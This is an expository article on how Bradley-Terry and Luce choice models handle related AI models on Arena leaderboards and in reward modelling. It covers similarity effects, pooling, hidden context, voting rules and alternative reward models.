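The researchers repeated the analysis on 135,634 votes on 53 newer models, cast from April to July 2025. The multipliers were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together they differed significantly from 1 (p = 0.004), but this dataset is too small to show that each one does separately. With the stricter minimum of 50 votes per pair, all three intervals included 1 or came very close to it.

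They also measured how similar the models' answers were. In the 2025 votes, similar wording predicted decisiveness so well that the family labels added little, but the labels still helped in the 2024 votes for which they had the answers. In both years, similar wording and formatting predicted decisiveness better than similar meaning did. This correlation doesn't show that similar wording affects decisiveness, because models from one lab share training methods that could affect both their wording and how people judge them.

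Correcting for family relationships hardly changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. On the 2024 data, the correlation between the original and corrected rankings was 0.9999. No model moved by more than 8 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, and no two versions or sizes of a model swapped places.

### How pooling can break the rule

The Arena pattern could arise even if every voter followed the Luce rule. Suppose one lab makes a new and an old version of a chatty model, and another lab makes a terse model. Half the voters like chatty answers and half like terse ones, with these values:

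| Model | Voters who like chatty answers | Voters who like terse answers |
|---|---|---|
| New chatty model | 8 | 2 |
| Old chatty model | 4 | 1 |
| Terse model | 1 | 8 |

Every voter chooses the new version of the chatty model over the old one with probability 2/3. Against the terse model, the new version wins 8/9 of the votes in one group and 1/5 in the other, an average of 54.4%. The old version wins 4/5 and 1/9, an average of 45.6%. The pooled odds against the terse model are therefore 1.19 to 1 for the new version and 0.84 to 1 for the old. By the product rule, the new version should beat the old one with odds of 1.43 to 1, or 59% of the time, but it wins 67% of the time.

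Disagreement about style pulls both results against the terse model towards 50%, but does not affect the vote between the two chatty models, which share a style. Under a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled votes, that vote would appear unusually decisive, although people judged it the same way as the others.

The constant-ratio property also fails, as it did for the commuters and the two buses. Adding the old version of the chatty model to the options raises the pooled odds of choosing the terse model over the new chatty model from 0.84 to 1.01.

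Prompts can take the place of voters in this example. If one lab's models are good at code and another's at poetry, pooling the two kinds of prompt has the same result. Bakshi and colleagues sorted the prompts in the newer data into 20 topics and scored each model separately on each topic. The multipliers did not shrink. However, 20 topics are too coarse to capture all the differences between prompts. The votes also cannot show whether the effect comes from disagreement between voters or from the way each person compares similar answers.

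### A menu of three answers

Because Arena shows only two answers at a time, its votes can test the product rule but not the rest of the choice axiom. Bakshi and his co-authors therefore ran an experiment with language models as judges, which let them control the menu. Eight models answered 200 Arena prompts. Four judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, then picked the best answer from menus of two or three, making 138,400 choices in total.

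The main test used two related models, S₁ and S₂, and an unrelated model, T. The judges chose from {S₁, S₂, T} and also from {S₁, U, T}, where U was another unrelated model about as strong as S₂. The researchers rotated the order of the answers because language models often favour a particular position. Under the choice axiom, the odds of T over S₁ should be the same in both sets. If S₂ takes votes mainly from S₁, those odds should be higher in the first set.

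With the choices pooled over all prompts, the log-odds of T over S₁ were higher by 0.10 on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16) when the third answer came from S₁'s relative, an increase of about 10% in the odds. The log-odds rose in 51 of the 64 combinations of judge and models. For comparison, they would rise by log 2, or 0.69, if the three options were equally strong and S₂ were a perfect duplicate of S₁, like Debreu's second Beethoven recording.

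The shift was smaller when the researchers compared choices within the same prompt, averaging 0.03 with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, each showed a clear shift of 0.12, while the other two showed none. Related models also tended to do well on the same prompts. The correlation between win rates across prompts was 0.35 for versions of one model and 0.09 for unrelated models. Part of the pooled shift therefore probably comes from mixing prompts, as in the example of code and poetry.

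Evidence from people is weaker. In the PRISM dataset, 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. If we treat the highest-rated answer as the person's choice, the similarity effect is clear for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

### Why the result may not apply to reward models

The answers that people compare to train a reward model often come from the same language model, so they are more closely related than answers from two versions of a model. If the Arena pattern applied to them, a reward model would misjudge the differences between them. The study does not establish that it applies, because an Arena score averages a model's performance over all prompts, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. If the pattern comes from this averaging, it may not appear in reward models.

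The researchers looked for the pattern in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. For two summaries written by the same language model, the multiplier was 1.17, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.24. But when they analysed the training and validation data separately, the estimates were only 1.02 and 1.08. Among summaries written by language models, similar pairs also had lower multipliers, the opposite of the Arena pattern. The researchers called the test inconclusive.

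The two uses of the Bradley-Terry model also differ in how much data is available for each item. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that models on a leaderboard meet many opponents, like sports teams. In reward modelling, people usually compare each answer only once, so we cannot check the product rule for a particular set of answers. A reward model has to rely on what it learned from comparisons of other answers.

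### Hidden context and voting

A reward model's input includes the prompt but usually no information about the person who made the comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from that input, such as their income or the instructions they received.

When a dataset compares all pairs of answers equally often, the Bradley-Terry model provably ranks the answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer an answer to each of the others. It is equivalent to a voting method in which each voter gives options points according to their rank. This fits with Zermelo's method, in which only each item's total wins matter, so if every item has played the same schedule, the one with the most wins has the highest value.

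Training a reward model on many people's comparisons is therefore a kind of election and has the known weaknesses of its voting rule. The points that Ann, Ben and Cat gave their drinks were a Borda count, so a reward model trained on their comparisons would violate Arrow's condition on group decisions in the same way. Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last.

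A majority with weak preferences can also outvote a minority with strong ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university applications and may mention a grant for low-income families. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 points of utility from this information, while the other 80% lose 1 point because they find it irrelevant. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but 80% prefer an answer without the information, so the reward model gives that answer a reward 1.39 points higher.

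More comparisons would not solve this problem. If low-income students gained only 2 points, the average user would lose 0.4 points, but everyone would vote as before. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many there are. Recovering the order is possible if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer, but not if it matters more for some answers than for others.

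One experiment trained reward models on a dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. It then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases. A model trained on both kinds of comparison, with no labels to distinguish them, did so in 25.1%.

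They then trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. Ranking answers by a score near the bottom of this range, which penalizes answers that people disagree about, reduced the rate to 13.4%. The model judged helpfulness with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the standard reward model. When they ranked answers by the average of the range, the rate rose to 32.1%, so the improvement came from avoiding disputed answers.

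### What the model learns when its assumption is false

The Bradley-Terry model still produces scores when people's choices do not fit it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that with enough data, training finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Here, that divergence is the average extra loss from using the model's probability for a pair instead of the true one. Pairs that people compare more often count more in this average.

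One test used artificial choices that violated the Bradley-Terry model but had a known closest fit. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached that fit, but the error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. On similar data that did satisfy the model, the error fell to 2.8 points.

The closest fit can even contradict a majority. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example with three answers. With one choice of numbers, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%. If they compare each pair 100 times, the results are:

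| Answer | Wins against the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 + 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 + 88 | 128 |
| C | 40 + 12 | 52 |

A majority prefers A to both B and C, but B scores highest because it has the most wins. If people compared only A with B and B with C, A would score highest. When the choice model is wrong, the ranking can depend on which pairs a developer shows people.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees the Bradley-Terry model will fit. For each prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer must be drawn independently from two different sources. Suppose one answer is three times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, and a second answer is half as common among the chosen as among the rejected. The odds that the first is chosen over the second are then 3 / 0.5, or 6 to 1. If someone writes each chosen answer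 by improving the rejected one, the two are not independent and the model may not fit.

### What pairs cannot reveal

Even when choices fit the model, they can be ambiguous. If people choose each of two answers half the time, the answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious mistake that few people notice. Xing describes both cases with a formula like the one in the Arena study, in which k instead measures how much attention people pay to the difference between the answers. A difference of 0.2 with a k of 1 and a difference of 2 with a k of 0.1 both give log-odds of 0.2, so more votes on the same pair cannot distinguish these two combinations. Even if we know k, making it a tenth as large means we need about a hundred times as many votes to find out which answer is better.

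Xing also tested whether one score per model could explain 15,001 Arena votes on 32 models. Circular patterns, which no set of scores can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance alone (p = 0.008). This is evidence against a single score per model, but using one lost only about 0.001 bits of information per vote after allowing for chance. The result does not show that limited attention was the cause, because the votes pool many people and prompts. Bakshi and his co-authors note that if near-copies are hard to tell apart, limited attention should make votes between them less decisive, but they found the opposite.

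Comparisons between two options also give little information about which options appeal to the same people. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) studied Thurstone's general model, in which the noise in different options' utilities can be correlated. They proved that no amount of data on pairs can determine all the correlations. In the example of the car and the two buses, every pair splits 50-50 whether or not the buses share their noise, so the difference can be detected only in choices among all three. They also proved that choices from menus of three are enough to identify the correlations, apart from changes to the utilities that would never affect a choice.

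The Arena study avoids part of this problem by using information from outside the votes. It tests only whether pairs that the researchers had already labelled as related are more decisive than others, rather than estimating every correlation.

### Alternatives to a single score

Cherapanamjeri and his colleagues used their model to predict which of two items a person would prefer, given that person's ranking of four others. On artificial data with equal average utilities and random correlations, the Luce rule was right 50% of the time. Their model was right 51% of the time when trained on pairs and 67% when trained on menus of three.

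On real data about films, jokes and sushi, the improvement almost disappeared. The model trained on menus of three ranged from about one percentage point worse than the Luce rule to two points better. Correlations may still help in choosing what to offer. The Luce rule recommended fatty tuna and ordinary tuna as the best two-item sushi menu, although many people like both. The model of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues replaced one of the tunas with sea urchin, because sea urchin appeals to people who care less for tuna.

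Another approach allows preferences to run in circles. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace each answer's score with a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each answer has two numbers, x and y, and

log-odds of A over B = x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

If y is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to x(A) − x(B), which is the Bradley-Terry model. But if we treat x and y as coordinates and space three answers evenly around a circle of radius 1, each answer beats the next one 70% of the time, and the third beats the first just as often. With enough numbers per answer, the formula can reproduce any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

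Zhang and colleagues report that their model learned artificial circular preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing. Their model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Because the circular preferences were constructed for the test, the model's success on them does not show how common such preferences are in people's judgements of answers.

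*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every rating on a scale. An answer that divides people can then have high probabilities at both ends. The paper reports 2.9% to 7.4% higher accuracy than earlier reward models. These models differ in size and in the language model they start from, so the new method may not account for the whole improvement. On one of the four benchmarks, a Bradley-Terry model scored 68.3%, compared with 65.3% for the best version of the new model.

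The main argument for keeping the Bradley-Terry model is that it needs few parameters. As Fang and colleagues note, it describes n items with n − 1 independent parameters, while a separate probability for every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. For the 129 models in the Arena data, that is 128 parameters instead of 8,256. With so many more parameters, a flexible model can fit chance variation rather than real patterns.

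Bakshi and colleagues compared several models on Arena votes held out from training. Their correction for related models reduced the average loss by only about 0.1%, almost entirely by predicting ties better. More flexible models, including one of Zhang's type, reduced the loss by at most 0.02% overall and did worse than the Bradley-Terry model on pairs absent from the training data.

Although the average gains were small, the correction helped with comparisons between relatives. On held-back 2024 votes, the Bradley-Terry model's log-odds for these comparisons were about 9% too close to even, and the correction roughly halved this error. However, when the researchers applied the multipliers estimated from the 2024 votes unchanged to the 2025 votes, they could not show that predictions of the winner improved.

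A lab that wants to know whether its new model beats the old one can avoid the problem by having people compare the two directly. In simulations based on the Arena estimates, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes on matchups with unrelated models were off by about 2.5 points, however many votes the researchers simulated.
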